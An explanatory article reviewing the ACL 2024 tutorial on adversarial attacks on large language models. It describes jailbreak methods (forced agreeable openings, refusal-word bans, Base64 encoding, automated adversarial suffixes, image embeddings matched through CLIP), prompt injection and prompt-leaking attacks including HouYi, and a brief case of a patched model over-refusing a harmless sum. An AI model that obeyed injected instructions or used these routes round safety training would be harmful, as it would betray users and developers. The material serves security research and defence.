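# The ACL 2024 tutorial "Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks"

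## What was the tutorial, and what did it ask its audience to know first?

"Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks" was a half-day tutorial on the security of large language models (LLMs). A group from the University of California, Riverside taught it in Bangkok on 11 August 2024, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly society for research on computers and human language. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers also train LLMs to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model behave wrongly, and by 2024 researchers had published many that got past this refusal training. The tutorial aimed to classify the attacks, explain why they work and review the defences.

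ACL selected six tutorials from 27 submissions in 2024. Three reviewers read each proposal. They considered clarity, novelty, timeliness, the instructors' experience and whether the teaching materials would be publicly available, according to ACL's *Proceedings of the Tutorial Abstracts* (2024). "Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks" ran on Sunday from 09:00 to 12:30 in World Ballroom B, at the same time as tutorials on brain activity and text simplification, according to ACL's programme, *Tutorials* (2024).

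The abstract has six authors: the doctoral students Yu Fu, Erfan Shayegani, Md Abdullah Al Mamun and Pedram Zaree, and the professors Nael Abu-Ghazaleh and Yue Dong. The opening slides of *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) add two more students, Quazi Mishkatul Alam and Haz Sameen Shahgir. All eight were at UC Riverside. Four work on computer security, three on language processing, and Shayegani on both. Abu-Ghazaleh's group had previously found attacks on processors, graphics chips and operating systems, which may be why the tutorial spends time on what an attacker knows and can access.

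The records disagree in small ways. The proceedings have "Shayegan" and "Md. Mamun Al Abdullah" where the slides have "Shayegani" and "Md. Abdullah Al Mamun". The schedule that the presenters posted online, before they had a date, runs from 10:00 to 13:00:

| Part | Minutes | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 15 | Dong |
| 2. Preliminaries | 35 | Abu-Ghazaleh, Fu |
| 3. Text-only attacks | 35 | Fu |
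| 4. Multi-modal attacks (images as well as text) | 25 | Dong |
| 5. Additional attacks | 15 | Abu-Ghazaleh |
| 6. Causes and defences | 40 | Abu-Ghazaleh |
| 7. Conclusion and future directions | 5 | Dong |

Two five-minute question periods bring this to three hours. The official slot was half an hour longer, probably to allow for a break.

The presenters put slides and a reading list online, and for the full list of papers they pointed to their own survey, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023). The survey is the best written guide to what the tutorial covered after the introduction. It dates from October 2023, ten months before the session in Bangkok, so it shows what the group had concluded by then, not what they said there. The tutorial also drew on newer work, since most of its papers came from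 2023 and 2024.

### "Can't we simply google it?"

The opening slides discuss a common objection to this research. People can already find instructions for making a firebomb through a web search, so why does it matter if a chatbot also provides them?

Fu and colleagues reply that adversarial attacks "are not really about information extraction". An attacker wants to make the model behave badly, and revealing dangerous information is only one way it can do so. A model might also spread propaganda or encourage a user to harm themselves. They also consider models built into other software, where a medical model could reveal patients' records and a coding model could insert flaws for someone to exploit later. A model that screens job applications could recommend a bad candidate whose résumé ends in an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to change the model's decision.

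This reply only partly answers the objection for a plain chatbot. Revealing harmful information still comes first on the presenters' list, and the objection holds where that information is easy to find. The software examples are much stronger, because search engines don't hold hospital records or make hiring decisions.

The survey opens with three invented cases that show the same difference. Alice manipulates a model into telling her how to build a bomb. Charlie, a dishonest seller, hides text or an image in a product page so that Bob's shopping assistant will recommend the product. Dana accidentally gives her programming assistant an adversarial example, and it writes a back door into her code. Alice is attacking the model she is using, while Bob and Dana are victims who wanted things done that a search engine could not have done for them.

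### Safety training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model typically learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text from websites, books and program code. Nothing in this stage teaches it to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues point out that users want a model that follows instructions usefully and safely, but pretraining has only made it good at continuing text, including the toxic text on the internet.

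Developers narrow the gap with further training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with suitable outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If the raters consistently prefer refusals over bomb recipes, the language model learns to refuse. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. The model learns a tendency to refuse, which can be strong for requests like those in the training data and weak for others.

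A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what it learned to refuse in safety training. The model's answer may be entirely correct, which makes it dangerous, whereas older attacks on image classifiers aimed to make the network give the wrong label.

Prompt injection, by contrast, usually targets an application. A developer who builds on an LLM combines instructions with outside material, such as an email or a web page, and the model receives it all as one stretch of text. Abdelnabi (2024), in *On Security and Safety Challenges Posed by LLMs*, a talk given two months before the tutorial, named this mixing of data and instructions as a feature of LLM applications. In a prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction when the application should treat that text as data. The survey's introduction defines prompt injection more loosely, as an attempt to directly produce a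 malicious output of the attacker's choosing, which would also include many jailbreaks. The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes Alice's case from Bob's.

### The attack as a formula

Adversarial attacks are older than chatbots. According to Shayegani and colleagues, two groups independently showed in 2013 that carefully chosen changes to an input could fool machine-learning models. For instance, a model might mistake an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. The best-known example, which the Riverside group put on its slides, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds a faint pattern of noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made such a picture by changing each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

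In its standard form, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta} \; J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's weights, which the attacker does not change. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. For images, researchers often measure the size of δ by the largest change to any single pixel value.

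To solve the problem, an attacker borrows the machinery of training. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight and moves the weights to lower it. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each part of the *input*, and moves the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

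Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and pulls the input back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated defence as a nested problem in which the attacker maximises the loss for given weights and the defender looks for weights that keep this maximum low. When they started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, so the starting point mattered little. Networks they trained against this attack still classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks in their tests, but only 46% of small colour photographs. Unlike conversations, these image tasks had a precise limit on how much the attacker could change the input and a clear right answer.

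The survey's formula for the attack minimises a sum that includes J, which conflicts with its own algorithm, where every step raises J. Minimising is correct for a targeted attack, where y is the particular output the attacker wants.

It may seem odd that changes too small to see can flip an answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with arithmetic that works even for the simplest model. Take a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "panda", a negative one "gibbon". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a picture scores +0.5. The attacker lowers by 0.1 every input that has a positive weight, and raises by 0.1 every input that has a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.001, but they all push the same way:

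$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1$$

The score drops from +0.5 to −0.5, and the model now labels the panda a gibbon. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

The budget applies to each input separately, so the damage grows with the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so with weights of the same size, a change of less than 0.001 per input would be enough. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Their experiments fit this argument. The one-step attack raised the error rate of a linear model that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the deeper network on random noise barely helped, as the example suggests,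 because random changes tend to cancel out.

Text is harder to attack this way because it is discrete, so a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can. The model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the weights can compute which direction to push it. But the point in that direction usually corresponds to no actual word, so the attacker has to search among real edits, such as swapping characters, replacing words or inserting sentences. Readers can see these edits, and a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, which makes it unclear what counts as a small change to a text.

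Fu and colleagues define adversarial attacks as inputs that "appear normal to humans", but a few slides later they illustrate a jailbreak with obvious gibberish. The definition comes from work on images and doesn't fully fit text. Visibility hardly matters for a jailbreak, since the person typing the attack has nobody to hide it from. Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, let attackers manipulate pixels again.

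### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The formula also assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires the model's weights. Whether that is realistic depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Shayegani and colleagues sort attacks along five dimensions, and the last four together make up the threat model:

| Dimension | Options |
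|---|---|
| Model structure | Text or code only; multi-modal; augmented with tools or outside information; federated (several parties train it jointly) |
| Point of entry | During use: the prompt, an image, retrieved documents, connected tools. During training: poisoned data |
| Attacker's access | White-box; black-box; grey-box |
| Attack type | Context contamination; prompt injection; manipulation of the augmentation |
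| Goal | Control the output; break the safety training; degrade performance |

White-box access means seeing the model's internal weights, and black-box access means seeing only its inputs and outputs. Grey-box access lies between them. For example, an attacker might know a model's original weights but not its weights after a company fine-tuned it (trained it further for its own purposes). This happens naturally with a product built on an openly released model.

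The survey's introduction describes black-box attacks too narrowly. It says an attacker can only build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack transfers to the real one. But the survey's chapter on jailbreaks shows that soon after ChatGPT came out, ordinary users were finding jailbreaks by trying prompts and seeing what happened.

Charlie's product page shows how the scheme works. The structure is an augmented model, since the assistant reads web pages. The point of entry is retrieved information, and the goal is to control the output. Charlie can write to the page and presumably has only black-box access to the model. The attack type is less clear. The survey describes contaminating the assistant's context, meaning that the planted material makes a favourable recommendation more likely later. If the planted text is an instruction and the assistant obeys it, the attack is also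 a prompt injection. Jailbreaks fill half of the survey's chapter on text-only models, but the table includes them under the goal of breaking safety training rather than as an attack type. The scheme therefore works better as a set of questions to ask about an attack than as a set of exclusive categories.

### Was it the first?

Zaree (2024), one of the presenters, describes the tutorial on a personal web page, *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks*, as presenting the "first comprehensive taxonomy" of adversarial attacks on LLMs, but the dates don't support calling it the first.

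On 16 June 2024, eight weeks before the Bangkok tutorial, seven researchers taught a half-day tutorial on much the same subject in Mexico City, at the conference of ACL's North American chapter (NAACL). Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wrote in their proposal, *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models*, that no tutorial at an ACL conference had covered the topic well in the previous four years. Their course was broader, with 35 minutes each on threats during training (such as back doors that an attacker plants through poisoned data), threats during use, privacy, and the protection of a model's copyright. Jailbreaks and prompt injection shared the 35 minutes on threats during use. The Riverside group spent 75 minutes on its three parts about attacks and another 40 on causes and defences, so it could cover fewer topics in more depth.

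The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an earlier taxonomy in January 2024, with voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI systems. The taxonomy, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), included language models and chatbots. SecurityWeek at the time quoted Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, who called it the most in-depth treatment he had come across and noted that it covered several forms of prompt injection and a well-known jailbreak.

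Zaree's description fits the survey better, because October 2023 is earlier than both. Arguably, NIST was also classifying attacks on AI in general, while the Riverside group dealt only with LLMs. But "comprehensive" is still an exaggeration when the survey is compared with the NAACL programme, and Shayegani and colleagues discuss earlier surveys that overlap with theirs. "An early taxonomy devoted to LLMs" would be accurate.

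A year later the emphasis at ACL had moved towards defending whole applications. In *Guardrails and Security for LLMs*, given on 27 July 2025, Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues (2025) set out to go beyond single-prompt attacks and show how to protect systems that hold long conversations. Guardrails are controls that keep a model's behaviour within set limits, for example by filtering its inputs and outputs. In the tutorial's tentative schedule, adversarial attacks are one of four topics in a 30-minute part on security. The rest of the three hours includes content moderation, dialogue, languages other than English, and ways of steering a model as it produces an answer. Derczynski had also taught at the NAACL tutorial.

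NIST revised its taxonomy in March 2025. According to the OECD, the new edition sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge, which is similar to the Riverside scheme. Its coverage of generative AI includes the security of AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks.

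## How can wording or an image undo a model's safety training?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model keeps the knowledge and skills it gained in pretraining. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why attackers can still reach them, and the Riverside survey relies on both throughout. In "competing objectives", the attacker words a request so that refusing would conflict with other things the model learned to do, such as following instructions and continuing a text plausibly. In "mismatched generalisation", the attacker puts the request in a form that the model understands from pretraining but that safety training didn't cover, so the model answers it like any other request.

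### Two ways for refusal to fail

Wei and colleagues demonstrated competing objectives with two simple attacks. In the first, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. That instruction is harmless on its own, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has agreed, a refusal is unlikely to follow, because in ordinary text people who have just agreed to help rarely decline in the next sentence. In the second, the attacker sets style rules that forbid the words models usually use to refuse. The model follows the rules, begins an answer and continues it.

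Wei and colleagues tried both attacks on GPT-4 in 2023, with a control for each, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The agreeable opening got harmful answers to seven requests (22%), against two (6%) when they asked for a neutral greeting instead. The style rules got harmful answers to eight (25%), against none for reversed rules that encouraged apologies, so the evidence for the second attack is a good deal stronger. They counted any answer that was on topic, accurate or not.

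For mismatched generalisation they used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models pick it up from the internet, but safety trainers probably never thought to include harmful requests written in it. The results for three models show how this weakness can grow with ability:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
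| A popular role-play jailbreak | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Base64-encoded requests failed against GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them and often complied. The role-play row shows that the smaller model wasn't safer overall, so greater ability removed some weaknesses and added others.

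None of the role-play attacks succeeded on Claude, but Claude also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. Anthropic had therefore probably trained it to reject the framing, which makes the result less impressive. Other attacks still worked on Claude.

The survey by Shayegani and colleagues misreads the bottom row as showing that attacks combining the two failure modes succeeded 100% of the time on all three models. The figure is actually the share of requests for which at least one of the 28 attacks worked. The best single combination reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, and the combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't follow them. The 100% figure is still the relevant one for an attacker with time to try every attack.

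### Why a larger model doesn't solve it

Wei and colleagues argue that more data and bigger models won't remove either weakness. For competing objectives they point to what RLHF optimises. In the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, the goal is roughly

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \; + \; \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

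Here π is the model in training, and r is the reward model's score for an answer y to a request x. The second term is a penalty that grows as π moves away from π₀, the model before this stage. The third rewards π for still predicting ordinary pretraining text z well. β and γ weight these two terms. Only the first term can favour refusal, and it must also favour helpfulness. The other two keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, including continuing text in the most likely way. Developers include them because a model trained without them tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well. So the training involves a trade-off between safety and other goals at any model size.

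Mismatched generalisation may get worse with scale, because each language, code or format a model learns gives attackers another way to write a harmful request, and they can combine these. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it, and a human rater may not either.

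Parity is hard to check because a developer would need to know everything the model can understand, and models gain abilities that nobody planned. For example, when Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to disguise requests in its own way, it produced Spanish text with look-alike symbols in place of letters. Parity also addresses only one of the two weaknesses. For the other, competing objectives, they suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pretraining.

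Their evidence is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their safety-training data, so nobody outside the companies could confirm that Base64 was missing from it. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as "a prominent hypothesis" and the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood.

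### The jailbreaks that people shared online

Ordinary users were exploiting both weaknesses before researchers named them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The survey cites the paper's first version, in which they found 666 jailbreaks among 6,387 prompts posted between December 2022 and May 2023. To test the jailbreaks, they had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's rules forbade, then put the questions to several models with a jailbreak attached.

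A later version extends the collection to December 2023, with 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts, and adds Google's PaLM 2. Its main success rates are averages over 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families of similar prompts. They barely differ from the survey's figures:

| Model | With a jailbreak, as the survey reports | With a jailbreak, later version | No jailbreak, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
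| GPT-3.5 | 70.8% | 68.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 | 68.9% | 68.5% | 44.2% |
| ChatGLM | 65.5% | 68.1% | 59.7% |
| Dolly | 89.0% | 87.0% | 85.7% |
| Vicuna | 64.8% | 65.6% | 47.7% |
| PaLM 2 | – | 55.5% | 52.8% |

The jailbreak success rates should be read against the last column, which shows how often each model answered with no jailbreak. The survey reports that Dolly answered 89% of the questions with a jailbreak and 85.7% without one. It presents the 89% as the worst resistance of all, but Dolly had no RLHF, so a jailbreak had hardly any refusal to undo. The other models also answered around half of the plain questions, because the 13 scenarios include political lobbying and legal advice, which models often don't refuse. GPT-4 wrote lobbying material less often with a jailbreak (91% of the time) than when asked directly (97%).

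The scenarios where models refused plain questions are more informative. GPT-4 answered 1.3% of questions about illegal activity when asked plainly and 54.4% when a jailbreak was added. Average success rates also understate what an attacker can achieve by choosing the most effective jailbreaks. Five jailbreaks worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

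OpenAI did respond to these jailbreaks. They succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 67.1% on the June version and only 10.3% on the November version. Yet the November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum was inside one of the old jailbreaks. The jailbreak's wording seems to have triggered the refusal, whatever the question inside. Shen and colleagues raised the success rate of the best jailbreak from 47.7% to 85.7% by misspelling a tenth of the words at random.

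### When a program writes the jailbreak

Patching of this kind at least has a limited number of targets while people write jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, removed that limit. Their program searches for an adversarial suffix to place after a harmful request, and its objective is

$$\min_{s} \; -\log p(a \mid q, s)$$

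where q is the request, s is the suffix and a is the opening of an answer that agrees to help. Making this number small means making the agreement likely. The objective says nothing about the harmful content that should follow. As in the hand-written attack that asks for an agreeable opening, the model's habit of continuing text does the rest. The target opening also repeats the request, because otherwise the search might settle on a suffix that gets a cheerful "yes" by changing the subject.

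A single suffix can work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2, two models whose weights are public.

This search is automatic and starts from an arbitrary string, so each run can produce a different suffix. If a company blocks one suffix, the attacker can run the program again to find another, and the supply is practically unlimited. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that manual patching no longer works against such attacks. They also see this as a case of mismatched generalisation, because safety training had never included anything like these strings.

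The search needs white-box access, but keeping a model's weights secret often didn't protect it. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes they built on Vicuna and a similar open model, Guanaco, also worked on commercial models that they could only query. Over 388 new requests, at least one of four suffixes succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. (The GPT-4 figure is from the paper's results table; its text gives 53.6%.) With no suffix, GPT-4 complied 8% of the time. Single suffixes succeeded much less often than the four combined, at most 34.5% of the time on GPT-4.

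Because suffixes transferred between models, anyone could use a free model to develop attacks on a closed one. But transfer had limits. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would make the two models behave similarly. When they ran the search for too long, the suffix fitted the open models more closely and began to work less well on the others.

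### Why images give an attacker more room

Language models had looked fairly safe from automated text attacks before Zou and colleagues published their suffix attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing search methods on Vicuna, and the better one made the model produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. They didn't take this as evidence of safety, because the methods also failed in test cases where brute-force search had shown that a successful input existed. They guessed that better searches would succeed, and the suffix attack appeared the following month.

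Image attacks avoided the difficulty of text attacks and easily made open vision-language models produce harmful text, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. A text attacker can choose from about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) with a vocabulary of 32,000, but the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another.

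Attacks like Carlini and colleagues' require white-box access to the entire vision-language model, since the attacker traces how each pixel affects the model's output. *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023), by three of the tutorial's presenters, describes an attack that needs much less access. It exploits the fact that many vision-language models use a ready-made image encoder, often OpenAI's publicly available CLIP, to turn the picture into an embedding. A connecting layer then passes the embedding to the language model, which never receives the picture itself, so two pictures with the same embedding have the same effect on the language model.

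The attack splits a harmful request in two. The text part is a vague, harmless question about how to make whatever the image shows. The image part supplies the forbidden subject in disguise. Starting from an innocent picture or plain noise, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \| E(x) - E(h) \|_2$$

where E is the encoder, h is a harmful image, and the bars measure the distance between the two embeddings. The result looks nothing like h to a person, but the language model receives nearly the same numbers. Safety training on text has nothing to catch, because the words are innocent. One such image also works with many questions, and one question with many images, so the attacker doesn't have to start again for each request.

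Shayegani and colleagues tested two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. They used eight forbidden scenarios, eight images for each, two questions and 25 repetitions, which makes 6,400 queries over the two models. Three volunteers who hadn't seen the inputs judged whether each answer was harmful, and they agreed closely. The images aimed at four kinds of target:

| What the image's embedding imitates | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
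|---|---|---|
| A harmful phrase, as CLIP's text encoder represents it | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of the written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the harmful thing | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The near-zero row is surprising because CLIP's makers trained it to place pictures near their captions. But its image and text embeddings still sit in separate regions. Shayegani and colleagues think the model can't process an image whose embedding is pushed into the text region, because that embedding is unlike any real picture's. The row also serves as a control, showing that the vague questions don't produce harmful answers by themselves.

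LLaMA-Adapter V2 did better, but this does not show that it is safer, because it is worse at understanding images in general. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected from Base64 attacks because it understood Base64 poorly.

These attacks probably did not undo much safety training. LLaVA uses a version of Vicuna, and in Shen and colleagues' tests a smaller Vicuna answered almost half of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak. LLaMA-Adapter V2 uses the original LLaMA, which Meta released without safety training. The experiment shows convincingly that an attacker can keep a subject out of the text by putting it in an image, but it is weaker evidence that this would overcome a model with a strong tendency to refuse.

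This is a grey-box attack because the attacker doesn't need the language model's weights but does need a copy of the encoder the target uses. The attack suits products built from public components, and would be harder to use against a company that trains its own encoder and keeps it private.

In the tutorial's opening slides, Fu and colleagues present image attacks as a case of mismatched generalisation, because adding images widens the range of possible inputs while safety training "remains in the textual domain". *Jailbreak in pieces* leaves open whether safety training on text and images separately would be enough, since an attacker could still split a request between them.

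### A harmful document and an ordinary task

Safety training can also fail on plain English requests if the trainers didn't anticipate the task. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, a paper from the same group presented at the Bangkok conference, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether models refuse to *process* harmful text as readily as they refuse to write it. They collected 6,985 harmful documents by jailbreaking Llama 2 and Vicuna, then asked Llama 2 to do everyday tasks with them, such as summarising them, translating them into Chinese or classifying their topics.

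The smaller version of Llama 2 summarised documents much more often than it translated them. Of 1,000 documents chosen for variety, it summarised 31.6% and translated 10.1%. Of the 1,000 most toxic, it summarised 17.4% and translated 2.3%. Google's Gemini Pro summarised 28 and translated 4 of a sample of 100.

The order of tasks also mattered. When the conversation already contained a summary of the document, Llama 2 translated 41.1% of the varied set, about four times as many as before. After a summary and then a judgement of the document's sentiment, it translated 61.0%. Starting with a translation left most of the other tasks no more likely to succeed, and some less, so doing any two tasks in a row doesn't explain the increase. A harmless document in the earlier turns also worked, often better than a harmful one. Fu and colleagues suggest a kind of inertia, in which a model that has begun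 to help continues without checking again.

They trace the difference to training. Instruction tuning includes many summaries of long documents, while safety training consists mostly of short questions. Llama 2 processed long harmful documents more often than short ones in most tasks, which fits this explanation, but they had no direct way to measure the balance between usefulness and safety.

A model may not need to refuse these tasks. Someone who asks for a summary of a harmful document already has the document, and a content moderator may have good reason to want a summary. The translations are more worrying because they can bring dangerous instructions to new readers. The scoring was also rough, since it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer was useless. The inconsistency between tasks is the more important result, because an attacker can choose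 the task the model is least likely to refuse.

### Newer models

Models tested in 2026 still have the first weakness. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tried 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 language models, using 4.6 million queries. When they wrote the opening of the model's response themselves, the attack success rate rose 3.4-fold on average. For one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, it rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. This attack requires more control than typing a request, and many chat products don't let users write the start of an answer. But it exploits the same dependence on the opening as the 2023 attacks by Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues.

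Researchers are also still testing the second weakness. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the idea that a model may resist several attack techniques individually but fail when an attacker combines them, because its safety training included nothing like the combination. Wei and colleagues' strongest attacks also combined techniques.

Both of these studies concern text. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied the two failure modes to models that take images. The rates in *Jailbreak in pieces* come from two 2023 models and can't be assumed to hold for current ones. A developer can narrow the gap in safety training by adding harmful images and harmful pairings of images with innocent questions. How well this works depends on whether the model learns to judge the whole request or only to recognize examples it has seen.

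## How can outside text take over an application built on a model?

Safety training targets harmful requests, so it gives little protection when an attacker asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email or recommending a shop. In a prompt injection, the task may be harmless in itself, but it comes from someone who should not be giving the assistant instructions.

Shayegani and colleagues illustrate this with a translation tool. The developer tells the model to translate the user's text into Persian in a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before whatever the user types. If a language student pastes in "Name three kinds of fish," the tool should return that sentence in Persian. But the model receives the instructions and the sentence as one stretch of text, and it may reply with three kinds of fish. An attacker can deliberately cause the same error that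 the student caused by accident.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes this to the models' architecture. In September 2022 Simon Willison, a software developer, wished for a way to send GPT-3 instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately, yet attackers could still inject commands through the data. By April 2023 Willison thought truly separating the two was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models of the time. Newer chat models receive labels that mark who wrote each part of the text, but the labels are part of the same text, and the models have only learned to give them weight.

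Shayegani and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes this worse, because a model that is good at following instructions also responds to them in places where it should ignore them. If so, this is another case of competing objectives, and better models should be easier to hijack.

### Hijacking the task and leaking the prompt

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, made some of the early measurements of such attacks. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, such as one for a grammar checker, and typed attacks into the space meant for the user's text. The attacker tries either to replace the application's task, here with printing a chosen phrase (goal hijacking), or to make the application reveal its system prompt (prompt leaking).

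Hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time on text-davinci-002, the most capable GPT-3 version tested. The rates for four older or smaller versions were between 13.8% and 30.5%, which roughly fits the idea that models that follow instructions better are easier to hijack. Success also depended on the phrase, with a harmless one working 70.0% of the time and a violent one 49.3%.

For prompt leaking, the survey gives a success rate of 28.6%, but this is probably a slip, since Perez and Ribeiro's own summary gives 23.6%. That was the rate for the best wording, and the rate for the worst was 2.9%. Later attacks succeeded much more often. According to Shayegani and colleagues, Zhang and Ippolito (2023) used fewer than 20 queries and extracted system prompts 73.1% of the time from Vicuna, 89% from GPT-3.5 and 81.9% from GPT-4. Filtering the output for the prompt doesn't help much, since the attacker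 can ask for the prompt in encoded form.

Companies care about prompt leaks because a competitor could use the prompt to copy the product. Zhang and Ippolito advised companies to stop treating the prompt as a secret, which still seems right. Promptfoo's *Black-Box System Prompt Leakage in Real-World LLM Applications* summarises a June 2026 study of 1,200 applications, over 80% of which leaked their prompts. Many developers had told the model not to reveal its prompt, but this did little to prevent leaks.

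### Toy applications and real products

Each of Perez and Ribeiro's applications was a single prompt with a slot for the user's text. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried the same kinds of attack on ten commercial products and had partial success on only two.

Many of the products treated the user's text as material to analyse. One helps people make decisions by rewording the user's decision and listing its pros and cons. When Liu and colleagues typed in a command, the product reworded and assessed it as if it were a decision. Other products required fixed formats for input and output, or cut off answers that took too long. These features blocked attacks, whether or not the developers had security in mind.

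Liu and colleagues then built an automated attacker called HouYi. They borrowed the idea from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends one database command and starts another. HouYi first uses the product normally to work out what it does. It then writes an input with three parts: something the product expects, a passage suggesting that this task is over, and the attacker's request. Another language model checks the response, and if the attack failed, HouYi changes the parts and tries again.

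HouYi succeeded with at least one of five kinds of attack against 31 of 36 products (86.1%). The 36 included the original ten. Ten vendors confirmed the weakness, including Notion, which had over 20 million users. Shayegani and colleagues mistakenly describe the 86.1% as a success rate for prompt leaking. Only 13 products leaked a prompt, and some of the others had no conventional prompt to leak.

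In many of the successes, the product did unrelated work, such as writing a sorting program, at its developer's expense. Liu and colleagues estimated that this could cost the developer of one free product $259 a day. But a general chatbot that writes a program on request has hardly been hijacked. They did not count such results as successes in the first ten tests but seem to have done so in the larger one, so the count of 31 may be somewhat too high.

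Toy applications therefore made simple attacks look more effective than they were against products with several processing steps. But the failure of simple attacks was weak evidence that those products were secure, because a method that adapted to each one worked against most of them. Liu and colleagues attributed the resistance of the other five to their design. Three used specialised models, one processed the model's output heavily, and one combined the language model with a speech model.

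### When the instruction waits in a document

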